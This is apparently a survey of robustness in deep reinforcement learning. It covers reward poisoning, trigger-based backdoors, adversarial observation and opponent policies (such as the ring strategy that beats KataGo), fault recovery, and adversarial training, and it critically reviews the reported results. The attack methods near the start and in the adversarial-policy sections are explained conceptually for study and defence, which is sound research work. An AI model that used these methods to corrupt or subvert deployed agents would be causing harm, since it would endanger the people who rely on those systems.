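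In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the reward during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could give a delivery robot extra reward for passing a certain address. The robot would then go there reliably, even in wind and with noisy sensors, and comparing its performance with and without disturbances would reveal no weakness. Robustness tests measure how well a policy maintains its behaviour, so they cannot detect a corrupted goal.

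A backdoor is a harmful response that an attacker has trained into a policy and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the camera image. Without the trigger the policy performs normally, so ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger consists of ten pixels at exact brightness levels, only about one random image in 10²⁴ contains it. A proof that covers small changes to normal observations can also miss the backdoor, because the trigger may change a few pixels by a large amount. Some defences therefore look for triggers, or their effects, while the system runs.

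### Agents that recovered while under attack

A policy can sometimes recover from an attack during training. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until their scores had nearly levelled off, then began to perturb frames with the gradient sign method. Each frame had a fixed probability of being attacked, and no pixel changed by more than 0.004. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the return fell and then climbed back, but at 0.8 and 1.0 the agents did not recover during the experiment.

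Behzadan and Munir suggest that the agent starts to recover once its experience memory contains enough perturbed frames to learn from. The recovered policies played almost as well as the original on clean frames, and better than it when the same kind of attack perturbed every frame. Performance returned while the attack was still under way, so the agent had adapted to new conditions. A policy with fixed weights cannot recover in this way.

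In the same experiment, agents that explored by taking random actions were more resistant, losing less of their return, while agents that explored through noise in the network's weights began to recover sooner. The experiment used only two games, so it at most suggests a difference between the exploration methods.

Later work made the recovery look much less significant. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with half of the frames under attack, following Behzadan and Munir's approach, and then tested them against the stronger ten-step gradient attack. In Pong these agents scored −21, as badly as agents without such training, and even on clean frames they averaged only about 10 out of 21. In BankHeist they scored 9 under attack, compared with 56 for ordinary agents. The 2017 agents had most likely adapted to one weak attack and gained little general resistance. Adversarial training, which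 builds on the same idea, has since produced better results with stronger adversaries and other changes to the training.

### Opponents that win by their behaviour

The humanoid runner that lost to Gleave and colleagues' blocker received accurate observations throughout. It had the information it needed, but its training had not taught it how to use it. In principle, a victim in this position is better off than one that receives false observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* points out that learning to beat a fixed opponent of this type is still an ordinary MDP, while learning against a fixed source of false observations is a partially observable problem.

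Even highly skilled agents can be vulnerable to hostile opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The adversary wins by inducing mistakes rather than by playing Go well. Its best-known strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, misjudge the danger to the ring and lose the whole group. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without computer help. It also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had never played.

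Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences, which were training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring, so success against known attacks is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, since the rules are fixed, the board is fully visible and the programs are far stronger than any human.

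An adversary can also be a bystander that shares the victim's environment but takes no direct part in its task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such bystanders. They rewarded the bystanders for damaging the victim and delaying its task, instead of using the victim's own reward, which an outsider usually cannot see. A second network estimated these rewards from the bystanders' partial view. The researchers tested the method in scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II and a driving simulator.

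| Scenario | Victim's success rate, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "1m" | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, "1c_vs_30zg" | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, "8m" | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, "MMM" | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

Three hostile cars at an intersection could block even a careful driver, so comparing these figures with and without the attack cannot show how much of the loss comes from a flaw in the victim's policy. An extra test in which the same number of bystanders moved at random would help to separate the effect of obstruction from that of the flaw.

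Peng and colleagues conclude that existing defences fail against their attack, but their results are mixed. In another StarCraft II scenario, retraining the victims against the bystanders raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. On these figures, retraining raises the overall success rate only if the bystanders appear in more than about 43% of games. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, kept the victim's success rate at 82% under attack in the "1m" scenario and at 98% without one. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the rate under attack dropped to 38%, still far above the undefended victim's 4%.

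### When the defence keeps changing

A reinforcement learning policy can also act as the attacker, in which case it has to cope with conditions that a defender keeps changing. Moving-target defence, a network security technique, repeatedly changes a system's configuration so that what an intruder has learned goes out of date. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, model it as a game over ten servers. An attacker's first probe of a server has about a 5% chance of success, rising to about 39% for the tenth probe if the first nine fail. The defender can reset a server, which erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven time steps. In the main version of the game, the attacker profits from offline servers as well as those it controls, so constant resetting would also help the attacker.

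A fixed attack can lose most of its value when the defender starts resetting servers. A simple attack rule that concentrates on the most-probed server scored about 79 against a defender who never resets anything. Its score fell to 37 when the defender reset servers according to how often and how recently the attacker had probed them. An attacker who does nothing scores 27.

A policy trained against a single opponent tends to overfit to it, so Eghtesad and colleagues trained the two sides in turn. Each new policy learned to beat a mixture of the other side's existing policies and then joined its own side's mixture, until neither side could improve. The defender's final mixture scored about 88 against each of three simple attack rules. The defender's reset rule scored slightly higher against all three, at 89 to 93, so the learned defence was not the best choice against unsophisticated attackers.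 However, the learned defence left attackers little to exploit. The simple attack rules scored about 46 against it, and in repeated runs of the full procedure the trained attackers ended with only 46 to 49. These results cover only attackers trained with DQN in a simplified network, and a better attacker may exist because each side learned only approximately best responses.

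## Unforeseen changes in the environment or the machine

A motor can weaken, a load can shift and a floor can get wet without anyone intending harm. Such disturbances may be permanent and change how a robot's body responds to every command. How well a policy performs after such a change depends largely on whether its designers allowed for it. Designers who planned only for loads of up to 3 kg have allowed for a 2 kg load, but not for a 4 kg load or a bent joint.

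### A guarantee with an edge

An ordinary MDP has one set of transition probabilities, P. The robust Markov decision process has a whole set 𝒰 of possible dynamics, such as one P for every load from 0 to 3 kg, and its solution is the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒰 of E_{π,P} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

For each policy π, the minimum is the expected return under the worst dynamics in 𝒰. The maximum selects the policy with the highest minimum. If the result is 75, that policy has an expected return of at least 75 under every P in 𝒰, including any that were never simulated.

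Researchers usually let the worst-case dynamics vary independently across states and actions, which makes the problem easier to solve. A robot may then have to plan for a floor that is icy wherever it steps and dry everywhere else. Few real floors are like that, so the resulting policy can be more cautious than necessary.

The guarantee holds only within 𝒰. Suppose a robot can use a fast gait or a careful one, and its designers assume its motors will keep between 80% and 100% of their strength.

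| Motor strength | Return, fast gait | Return, careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 85 |
| 80% | 60 | 75 |
| 70% | 45 | 0 |

Within the assumed range, the worst case is 60 for the fast gait and 75 for the careful one, so the robust choice is the careful gait. At 70% strength, however, the careful gait fails completely while the fast one still earns 45. 𝒰 did not include 70%, and including it would reverse the choice. Designers can't solve the problem by including everything, because if 𝒰 contains a dead motor, every policy has a worst case of zero and the formula can't rank them.

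### Randomised training

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare a policy for varied conditions. For each training episode, the simulator draws new settings ω, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, and the policy learns to maximise its average return:

max over π of E over ω ∼ D of E_{π,ω} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The designers choose the distribution D, and settings outside it play no part in training, so nothing ensures that the policy will handle them. Even inside D, a high average reward is a weaker guarantee than a high worst-case reward, because the policy can still fail in rare settings. For example, a policy that scores 100 in 99% of the simulated settings and 0 in the rest averages 99, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 95 in all of them.

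Randomised training does not always help with faults inside the range it covers, either. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) trained a randomised policy as a comparison for their own method, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. In 80% of episodes the simulator introduced a fault, such as weaker motors, a heavier body, stiffer joints or different ground friction, with severities from the same ranges as the later tests. The randomised policy beat an SAC policy trained without faults in six of nine tests, including all three on a simulated humanoid. But on HalfCheetah, its reward was 14% lower with weak motors and 31% lower with stiff joints.

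One likely reason is that a policy without memory cannot detect weak motors from a single observation, so it has to use one response that is tolerable in every case. A second comparison policy estimated the type and severity of the fault from recent states and actions. It performed best on HalfCheetah with weak motors and stiff joints, but on the humanoid it did worse than the policy trained without faults. Both the randomised policy and the fault-estimating policy failed when a fault from outside the training distribution appeared after a period of normal operation.

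### Adding a correction to a frozen policy

Retraining a policy after a fault takes time and data, and it may invalidate the tests that engineers ran on the old network. An alternative is to leave the network's weights alone and add a small correction uₜ to its action:

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ

In two methods from the same group, the correction has its own weights, which change while the robot operates. The first is the cerebellar-inspired controller, named after the cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) then introduced stricter limits on the correction, called the Stability Alignment Gate.

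Neither controller receives any information about the type of fault. Both monitor a running average of the reward instead. The cerebellar controller adjusts its correction when this average falls more than 0.3 below its best value so far, or when it has not improved for 100 steps. The Stability Alignment Gate scales the correction continuously by a factor

γₜ = γ_min + k (J* − J̄ₜ) / (J* − J_min)

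where J* is normal performance, J̄ₜ is current performance, J_min is the lowest performance since the drop began and k is a constant. (The full version also keeps γ within fixed limits.) At the bottom of the drop, the fraction is 1 and the correction has its greatest weight. The fraction is 0.5 when the robot has regained half of the loss, and zero when performance is back to normal.

Both methods therefore need a reward signal while the robot is working, which is easy to provide in a simulator but often difficult elsewhere. The signal also creates a weakness that a frozen policy alone does not have, because false rewards could trigger the correction when nothing is wrong or suppress it when the robot needs it.

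The reward shows that something is wrong but not which joint is responsible, so the correction learns from a more detailed signal. For the cerebellar controller, Jayasinghe and colleagues recorded how each joint moved when the frozen policy ran without faults. During operation, the controller compares each joint with the recording at the same point in the gait cycle and computes

r = ė + Λe

where e is the error in position, ė is the error in velocity and Λ sets their relative weight. If the recorded knee angle is 0.40 radians and the actual angle is 0.30, then e is 0.10, and the correction learns to push the knee forward in similar situations. The controller expands 18 inputs into 2,500 fixed random features and adjusts only the weights that combine them. One set of weights learns quickly and fades, which suits a passing bump. Another learns slowly and lasts, which suits a permanently weak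 motor.

This kind of learning needs no trial and error, but it assumes that the old movement is still the right one. If a leg jams, the best gait may be a limp that does not match the recording, and the correction would then work against the limp.

An unlimited correction can do more harm than good, and the simplest safeguard is to cap its size. On HalfCheetah, whose commands run from −1 to 1, the cerebellar controller can change each command by at most 0.15. The Stability Alignment Gate also checks direction. If a joint's correction has the opposite sign to the policy's command, the gate multiplies the correction by a factor κ below 1. With κ = 0.25, for example, a correction of −0.2 to a command of +0.6 shrinks to −0.05, while a correction of +0.2 passes unchanged. The cerebellar controller checks direction more crudely, dropping the whole correction if it opposes the policy's action overall.

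The direction check suits faults that call for more of the same action, such as a weak motor. If a motor starts to respond more strongly, the right correction is to reduce the command, but the gate suppresses most of that correction. Jayasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the check depends on how the commands are encoded and assumes the policy's action is still broadly right. They prove that the gate never increases the opposing part of a correction, which is much weaker than proving stability.

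On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, these limits mattered more than the complexity of the correction. When ground friction rose to 2.1 times its normal value, neither the frozen policy nor an unlimited correction regained half of the lost reward within 4,500 steps. Capping the correction's size allowed it to do so in 3,834 steps. Adding the direction check reduced this to 448 steps, scaling by the reward to 409, and giving extra weight to joints with persistent errors to 189. With four times as many features, the unlimited correction still failed and the full method slowed to 339 steps, but the version with only a cap improved to 777.

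### How well the corrections worked

In the Go1 experiments, a change occurred at step 500 of a 5,000-step run and lasted until the end. Jayasinghe and colleagues ran 30 trials for each condition and counted the steps until the robot had regained half its lost reward.

| Change | Steps, frozen policy | Steps, with correction | Final reward, frozen policy | Final reward, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
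| Motors at 76% strength | Over 4,500 | 3,962 | 43% of normal | 67% of normal |
| Mass up 15% | 1,950 | 168 | 100% | 104% |
| Friction at 2.1 times normal | Over 4,500 | 189 | 93% | 97% |

The paper's abstract reports that recovery time on Go1 fell by up to 87%, although the figures for added mass give a reduction of 91%. Both percentages make the benefit seem larger than it was. Even without the correction, the heavier robot's average reward during the recovery period was 100.1% of its earlier level, so the drop must have been small or brief. The correction raised the total return by about 9%.

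Weak motors caused a serious loss, and the correction worked less well against them. The robot ended at two-thirds of its normal reward, and seven of the ten comparison methods regained half of their losses sooner. That target differs for each method, and two classical adaptive controllers that reached theirs early still averaged only 37% and 40% of their normal reward. But PEARL, which had trained on varied dynamics, averaged 91% and collected a total reward of 18,260, compared with 13,520 for the correction. A policy trained against an adversary that alters the dynamics also recovered sooner. These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that recovery speed depends on how a controller applies its corrections, not on earlier exposure to variation.

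The abstract also reports cuts of up to 48% on Cassie (a two-legged robot), 30% on the H1 humanoid and 20% on Scout (a wheeled robot). On Scout, the advantage narrowed under the heaviest load.

As Go1's motors weakened further, the robot's movement stayed within bounds up to the same point with or without the correction, and beyond that point both versions failed. The correction therefore sped up recovery from changes that the frozen policy could already survive, but did not widen the range of single changes the robot could survive, although it did reduce crashes when severe motor weakness and a change in friction occurred together. Single changes outside this range require another measure, such as a backup policy that takes control.

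The frozen policy had been trained under one fixed set of dynamics, so every test lay outside the range assumed in training, yet it survived many of them. The designers have grounds for confidence only within that range, and the policy may fail just outside it or only far from it.

The hardware evidence is weaker. On a ViperX robot arm with weakened actuators, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps, the reported 19.5% reduction. With ten trials per condition and standard deviations of 244 and 186, the difference is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance unless the trials were closely matched. When the actuators had a dead zone, in which small commands have no effect, recovery time fell by only 5%. The gains shrank under the most severe faults because the arm could no longer fully carry out the corrections.

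The cerebellar controller produced large improvements in return, though only in simulation. Jayasinghe and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each fault:

| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Randomised training | Fault estimation | Cerebellar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, stiff joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, high friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
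| Ant, weak motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, stiff joints | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, high friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, stiff joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The correction raised the frozen policy's return by 20% to 100% in these tests, which all used moderate faults. At some of the highest severities, the humanoid did worse with the correction than without it. Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute this to failures of balance and coordination that correcting individual joints cannot repair. Their "do-no-harm" claim therefore holds only for operation without faults, where the correction changed HalfCheetah's return by less than 0.5%.

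If a fault persists, the learned correction can be converted into fixed weights and the online learning switched off. Separate weights were fitted for each fault and severity, then tested on the same fault. The results therefore show that a robot can retain a correction, but not that it can apply it to a new fault.

### An arm on a shaking base

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a limited correction, but with the roles reversed. A conventional controller moves a six-joint robot arm, and the learned policy supplies the correction. A disturbance observer estimates unwanted forces by comparing the torque that the arm's motion implies with the torque that the controller applied. It smooths the estimate to suppress noise, so it largely misses disturbances faster than about 1.8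 cycles per second. The policy estimates what the observer misses. Kim and colleagues trained it with PPO in simulation, using oscillating torques, impacts, changes in friction and added loads. The policy's weights do not change during use, but it takes the arm's recent history into account.

The limit on the policy's torque depends on the arm's tracking error x, which combines errors in joint position and velocity:

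ρ = 4.78 (‖x‖² − 0.05²) newton-metres, or zero if this is negative

The policy may apply no torque when the arm is close to its intended path, and more as the error grows. This limit comes from a stability argument, but at a typical error of 0.1 it allows only about 0.04 newton-metres, while the disturbances that the policy has to cancel can exceed one newton-metre. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped it at 3 newton-metres. By their own formula, this raises the guaranteed bound on the error from 0.05 to about 0.79, so the guarantee is loose even under the conditions it assumes. Still, when they replaced the policy with one that pushed in the same direction as the disturbance, the limit kept the error bounded, whereas without it the error grew strongly.

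In a test of a disturbance absent from training, a crank shook the real arm on a sliding base at 150 revolutions per minute. The policy reduced the path error by 38.0% compared with the observer alone, from 16.06 to 9.96 millimetres. Under the familiar combination of oscillating torques and an added 500-gram weight, it reduced tracking error by 27.8% on a circular path and 16.7% on a figure of eight.

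Training had not included a shaking base, but it had included the base's main effect on the joints, an oscillating torque. The base shook at 150 revolutions per minute, or 2.5 cycles per second, which is the highest frequency in the training range. Kim and colleagues explain that the vibration's effect lies within the disturbances represented in training. The test is good evidence that designers can prepare for causes they have not listed, provided that they cover the effects. It provides no evidence about effects outside the training range, where the policy may misjudge the disturbance and only the loose limit on its torque would remain.

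### Pushes and falls

A push or a fall does not change the robot's body or the physics around it. The policy only has to recover from an unusual state under the same dynamics, and training can include such states.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, trained a simulated G1 humanoid with an extra reward for keeping its momentum, foot contacts and contact forces similar to those in reference movements. After pushes that changed its velocity by 3 metres per second, the robot stayed up in 91.4% of trials. The figure was 73.4% for AMP, which rewards similar joint movements instead, and 5.5% for reinforcement learning without reference movements.

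Average recovery time was 2.48 seconds, compared with 4.76 for AMP, but most of the difference comes from fewer falls. The average counts each fall as a fixed recovery time, which must be at least about 10.5 seconds because the policy that fell in nearly every trial averaged 10.52. At 10.5 seconds per fall, AMP's additional falls account for about 1.9 of the 2.3 seconds between the two methods.

Lee and colleagues also report the strongest push that each robot withstood more than 80% of the time. It was 115.5 newton-seconds for their method and 99 for AMP, a difference of 16.7%. They tested in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, so the two results are one step apart. AMP's figure may be too high, because its success rate at 99 newton-seconds was 73.4%, below the 80% threshold, so the real gap could be wider.

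The method's success rate depends heavily on the number of consecutive time steps over which it compares movements. The rate was 91.4% with eight steps, 49.2% with four and 33.6% with sixteen. In a trial on a real G1, the robot recovered from repeated pushes by hand, but the trial did not measure a success rate.

In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in a humanoid robot that moves boxes. Once the box was halfway to its target, they applied 2,000 newtons to the robot's pelvis for 0.3 seconds, enough to knock the robot over. In other runs, they applied 200 newtons to the box for 0.2 seconds. They compared their policy with OmniContact, which plans a new reference movement after a disturbance.

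| Task and method | Success, undisturbed | Box disturbed | Robot knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, I-BFM | 94.3% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Carrying, OmniContact | 92.7% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| Pushing, I-BFM | 75.0% | 46.0% | 74.3% |
| Pushing, OmniContact | 42.0% | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Kicking, I-BFM | 70.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Kicking, OmniContact | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

I-BFM recovered well from falls in all three tasks, and its largest loss occurred when the box moved during pushing. Han and colleagues credit broad exploration during training, which lets the policy pursue the same goal from many unusual states instead of returning to a planned movement. This explanation is plausible but untested, because their ablation removed a different component. Their hardware trials, like those with ADP, give examples of recovery but no success rates.

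### What counts as unforeseen

A disturbance can be absent from a policy's training and still be familiar to the people who designed the test. The frozen policies in both papers by Jayasinghe and colleagues had not been trained on the faults, and the controllers received no fault labels. But the researchers chose the faults, and randomised training usually includes weaker motors, extra mass and altered friction. They also calibrated the Stability Alignment Gate separately for each type of robot. In the ADP experiments, every method trained with pushes of increasing difficulty, so the pushes were not absent from training.

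The choice of faults also affects how much recovery is possible. In the humanoid tests of the cerebellar controller, Jayasinghe and colleagues weakened and stiffened only the hips, knees and ankles, because similar faults in every joint made the robot collapse almost at once with or without the correction. That was reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the average gains come from faults selected to be survivable. The experimenters likewise chose both the randomised policy's training distribution and the fault outside it on which the policy failed. That test confirms that the policy can fail on faults outside its training distribution, but does not show how often a working robot would encounter them.

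A controller can be tested on faults its designers did not anticipate if a second team chooses the faults after the first has finalised the controller and all its settings. The faults would preferably come from the maintenance records of real machines. Some ordinary faults would break the assumptions behind online correction. If a technician reconnected a motor the wrong way round, the policy's commands would point in the wrong direction, and the Stability Alignment Gate would suppress the correction the robot needs. If a joint sensor shifted by a few degrees, the cerebellar controller would register a tracking error in a joint that is moving correctly, and could learn to push the joint out of place.

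## Defences built in during training, and what they cost

Randomised training exposes a policy to varied conditions, but random draws seldom include the worst case. Some methods search for it by training the policy against an adversary that learns at the same time. Others add a penalty to the training loss whenever a small change to the input would change the policy's action. Neither approach adds a component that has to run during use, but both can lower performance in undisturbed conditions, and the protection may not extend to perturbations that the designers left out.

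### Training against an adversary

For physical disturbances, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cite robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from 2017, as the standard example. A second agent observes the state of the simulation and applies disturbances, such as forces on the robot's body. Its reward is the negative of the robot's. The aim is

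max over π of min over ξ of E_{π,ξ} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the robot's policy and ξ the adversary's. This resembles the robust MDP, with a learned opponent in place of an exact search for the worst dynamics. The resulting policy has no guarantee, because the adversary may have missed the most harmful forces. Like the solution of a robust MDP, it can also be too cautious, because the adversary chooses a new force at every step.

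*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the idea to false observations, under the name alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Training alternates between two steps:

ν ← arg min over ν of J(ν, π), with the policy π fixed

π ← arg max over π of J(ν, π), with the adversary ν fixed

J(ν, π) is the expected return when π acts on the observations that ν reports, all of which must lie within ε of the true ones. Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium where neither side can improve alone. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, suspect that practical training often doesn't reach it, because the two sides have to learn at well-matched rates.

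In their example of what such training can teach, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, or a long, wide one, which is better in fog. A policy trained with false observations for whole episodes can learn to take the wide bridge. A policy trained only to react less to small errors may walk more steadily but still choose the narrow one.

The adversary has to learn from its own experience, so training takes more simulation. In Nakanishi and colleagues' comparison, ATLA agents used 10 million simulation steps on HalfCheetah and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as ordinary PPO agents. On Ant, the adversary also has to choose 111 false readings at every step, although the robot has only eight motor commands. PA-ATLA, a variant based on the attack in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, has the adversary choose eight target commands instead, then uses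 gradients to find a false observation that pushes the policy towards them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates the perturbation on the readings that matter most, and reports that training against this attack also makes agents more robust.

### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2020 paper introduced the state-adversarial model, showed that a policy loses little under attack if false observations hardly change its actions. Their training methods, SA-DQN and SA-PPO, encourage this directly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the general form as

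L = L_ordinary + κ R

where κ sets the weight of the penalty R. In SA-DQN, if a* is the action with the highest value at the true state s, the penalty is

R(s) = max { max over ŝ ∈ B(s), a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Suppose "left" is worth 5.0 and "right" 4.6 at the true state, but at the worst point in the ball "left" is worth 4.7 and "right" 4.9. An attacker could then reverse the choice, and the penalty is 0.2. Training lowers the penalty by adjusting the network until "left" has the higher value everywhere in the ball. Once its margin is at least c everywhere, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect.

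A PPO policy for a robot usually outputs an average command μ for each motor and a spread σ around it. SA-PPO penalises the largest possible change in this distribution, which for a fixed spread is

R(s) = max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of ½ Σᵢ [ μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s) ]² / σᵢ²

If σ is 0.1 and a false observation can shift one command by 0.2, the penalty is 2. Halving the shift reduces the penalty to 0.5.

Finding the maximum is the difficult part. The trainer can compute bounds on the network's output over the whole ball, or use gradients to search for an observation that makes the penalty large. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so the gradient search needs a random nudge to start. Andam and colleagues found that an error in the original code made this nudge far too small early in training, and that the error carried over into later projects. Results that relied on this search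 may therefore understate how well the penalty can work.

RADIAL, another penalty method, uses bounds throughout. For a DQN agent, it computes the highest and lowest value each action could have within the ball of allowed perturbations, and penalises overlap between the ranges of a better action and a worse one. For a PPO agent, it computes the usual loss as if an attacker had minimised the probability of every good action and maximised that of every bad one.

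SA-DQN, SA-PPO and RADIAL all treat each state separately, so they don't account for harm that builds up over an episode. WocaR-RL adds an estimate of that harm without running an attacker in the simulator. It trains an extra network, Q_wc, towards the target

y = r + γ min over â ∈ A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, â)

where A(s′) is the set of actions that some false observation within the ball could cause in the next state. Suppose the current reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the policy's usual next action is worth 10, and the worst action that an attacker could cause is worth 2. The ordinary target would be 1 + 9 = 10, while the worst-case target is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values. WocaR-RL also gives the smoothness penalty more weight in states where a wrong action is costly, although Andam and colleagues report that the published code omits this weighting.

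### The price in undisturbed conditions

Nakanishi and colleagues developed VALT, a method that trains an agent against an adversary without extra experience. The adversary loses whatever the agent gains, so its value estimates are the agent's with the sign reversed, and the agent's critic can supply them. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a model that is more likely to produce false observations with low values. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with a gradient search for the worst observation. Both build on SAC, which reuses old experience and so learns from fewer steps than PPO.

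The table compares VALT with other methods under eight attacks, including random noise and four learned adversaries. The first number in each cell is the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest average return under any of the eight.

| Training | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
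| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| PPO, ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PPO, WocaR-RL | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC, undefended | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
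| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

Among the SAC agents, the defences greatly reduced the undisturbed return only on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS lowered it by 45%. This may be because the fastest gait depends on accurate readings, so a policy that has to tolerate errors of 0.15 must run more slowly. The undefended SAC agent earned 6,411 under random noise of that size, more than VALT-EPS earned without noise, so the defence is not worth using on HalfCheetah if the only problem is random sensor noise. On Ant, by contrast, random noise reduced the undefended agent's return to 996, while VALT-SOFT still earned 6,552.

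The smoothness penalty gave better worst-case performance than VALT with SAC on Walker2d and with PPO on Ant, although the PPO agent needed 10 million steps on Ant and VALT only 3 million. Each row shows one policy per task, the median of several trained, tested over 20 episodes per attack, so small differences mean little.

Defences may not have to reduce normal performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that if no permitted false observation changes which action is best, the policy that is optimal in normal conditions is also optimal under attack. They attribute the fragility of ordinary agents to training that minimises average error, because a network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong at a few inputs that an attacker can find. They therefore propose minimising an approximation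 of the largest error.

Their theorem doesn't cover states where a false observation changes the best action, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' three-state counterexample. They argue that such states make up a negligible part of complex tasks. This is plausible for Atari, because changing each pixel by one brightness level doesn't hide the ball. It is less convincing for cart-pole, where a small observation error when the pole is nearly upright can reverse the direction in which the cart should be pushed. The policy may visit the excluded states most often even if they make up little of the state space.

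### Brighter, blurred and tilted images

The ε-ball contains small changes to individual inputs, but a slipped camera or a brighter screen changes the whole image. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training helps against such changes. Korkmaz trained policies to play the Atari games BankHeist and Pong, some with an ordinary DQN variant and others with SA-DQN or RADIAL, then applied six changes to the images without using any knowledge of the policies.

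The table shows the percentage of the possible loss in score that each change caused, where 0% means the score was the same as without disturbance and 100% means it fell to the game's minimum. Each cell lists the results for the ordinary policy, SA-DQN and RADIAL, in that order.

| Change to the image | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% / 88% / 96% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
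| Compression artefacts | 98% / 96% / 100% | 96% / 100% / 100% |
| Altered perspective | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% / 100% |
| Blur | 98% / 0% / 99% | 100% / 81% / 90% |
| Rotation | 100% / 100% / 99% | 99% / 100% / 100% |
| Shift | 99% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Several of the changes were slight. In BankHeist, almost every policy collapsed under a rotation of 1.4 degrees or a shift of one pixel in each direction. When all the policies fail, the comparison cannot be used to judge which training was better. The main exception is blur, which SA-DQN resisted almost completely in BankHeist.

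Korkmaz argues that adversarial training made policies worse, based on a separate test that varied the strength of the compression artefacts, brightness, rotation and contrast. Over a wide range of settings, ordinary policies kept more of their performance than adversarially trained ones. In one example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy lose nearly all its performance but had a negligible effect on the ordinary policy. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, 3.1 is just over 1% of the range.

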